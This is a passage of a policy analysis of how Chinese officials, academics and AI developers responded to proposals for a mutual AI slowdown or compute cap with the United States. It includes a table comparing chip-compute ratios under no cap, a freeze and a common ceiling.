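Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, chaired the discussion. He is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Xue said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, so his view of the danger is close to Amodei's, but he preferred continuous checks on models' behavior over a slowdown.

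None of the three endorsed a mutual limit on pace or compute, although the participants were open to working with the United States on safety. Gao's position is the most compatible with a mutual limit. If regulators in both countries agreed on how to recognise a system that might change its own goals, they could both ban it without capping chips. They would have to inspect models, which is harder than counting chips. Gong's proposal requires less of a rival, because a country can adopt aviation-style reporting alone and lose very little.

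Xinhua's report on the same forum did not mention the argument about slowing down. It quoted university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary on the need for clear legal frameworks and on Hong Kong's suitability for hosting international talks.

### What developers have said

The best-known reply from inside a Chinese AI company came from an engineer whom the South China Morning Post identified as Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who reportedly worked on its V4.1 models. He wrote on his personal WeChat account that companies should supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do so. He was particularly opposed to Anthropic controlling it, according to ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026), and compared that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

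Liu was speaking for himself, and he objected more to concentrated power than to caution about safety. Supporters of compute caps often share that objection. A cap on each company would stop any one of them from accumulating most of the world's chips, but it would not make them publish their models, which is what Liu cares about most.

Chinese developers, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, released 16 models in one month around the time of Amodei's September essay, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which relays Nikkei Asia's reporting. Nikkei's reporters saw this as a sign that Chinese companies had little interest in pacing. The releases are weak evidence of that, since companies usually plan releases well in advance and American companies also kept releasing models that autumn.

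Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports Bloomberg's finding that senior executives in China's AI industry had generally not advocated slowing down as a safety measure. This does not mean they rejected a mutual limit, which nobody had formally offered them. Neither Mint nor NDTV Profit quotes an official reply from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Moonshot or ByteDance to the calls for a slowdown, so the companies' positions on a joint slowdown or a compute cap remain unknown. When Tencent's president spoke publicly in November, he discussed the effect of the new American chip rules on his business.

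Yutong Zhang of Moonshot said at the 2026 Davos meeting, before the autumn's debate, that Chinese companies matched the performance of the leading laboratories with 1% of their resources (Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy*). If that were generally true, a cap on compute would barely slow a company like hers. But Moonshot reportedly expects that losing overseas compute could double the time between its major models, which suggests that chips matter much more than her figure implies.

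### Why a country short of chips might refuse a cap, or want one

On 17 November the commerce ministry protested against the previous day's American rules on renting advanced chips abroad. It expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition", said that the rules went against understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. It also asked for talks. The ministry was objecting to a limit imposed by another country, so its protest doesn't show how it would respond to an offer of equal limits on both sides. Two days later Xi was still calling for cooperation on AI safety.

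The dispute makes it harder to persuade Beijing to accept a cap. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked: if Washington wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" A country that already has fewer chips than it wants has little reason to promise to hold even fewer. If its promise allows more chips than it can obtain, it gives up nothing, but its rival gets little reassurance.

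Yet the trailing side could gain more than the leader from a mutual cap. The table shows American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute. It assumes that the five big American companies start with 14 million H100-equivalents and China with 2.8 million, as estimated for the end of 2025. It also assumes, for illustration, that without a cap American compute would grow 2.5-fold each year and Chinese compute would double.

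| | No cap | Both freeze at present holdings | Common ceiling of 14 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After one year | 6.3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| After two years | 7.8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| After three years | 9.8 | 5 | 1 |

Under the common ceiling, China would catch up in about two years and four months without giving up any chips. The ceiling would help China even if its chip industry grew faster than America's. If Chinese compute tripled each year, China would need almost nine years to catch up without a cap but only about 18 months with one. An American government that wanted to preserve its lead would therefore refuse this ceiling.

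A freeze would be a much worse deal for China. It would stop the gap from widening, but after three years China would have an eighth of the compute it would otherwise have had. The government's plans depend on using AI throughout the economy. Gong told the Davos meeting that China's "AI Plus" plan aims for 70% adoption of AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and that it emphasises use over building human-level AI. A cap on total compute would restrict that use, but a limit on training alone would leave most of it unaffected.

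The gain from a common ceiling also depends on whether China can buy or make enough chips to reach it. If American export controls held Chinese growth to 25% a year, China would need more than seven years to reach the 14 million. Lee's question therefore applies most to proposals like Amodei's, which combine joint restraint with continued chip controls. Washington could make a cap more attractive by selling China chips up to the ceiling, though Beijing might not value the offer much. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, as they tried to build their own supply.

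Chinese leaders may also doubt that they need a cap to catch up. Qi cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7% in 2026, despite the large difference in compute. If Chinese developers can stay that close by using chips efficiently and learning from American models, a ceiling on American compute would help Beijing less. It could also slow China down by leaving its developers less to copy. If the new chip rules and the safeguards against distillation widen the gap in 2027, a common ceiling will appeal more to Beijing, but Washington will risk losing a larger lead by accepting it.
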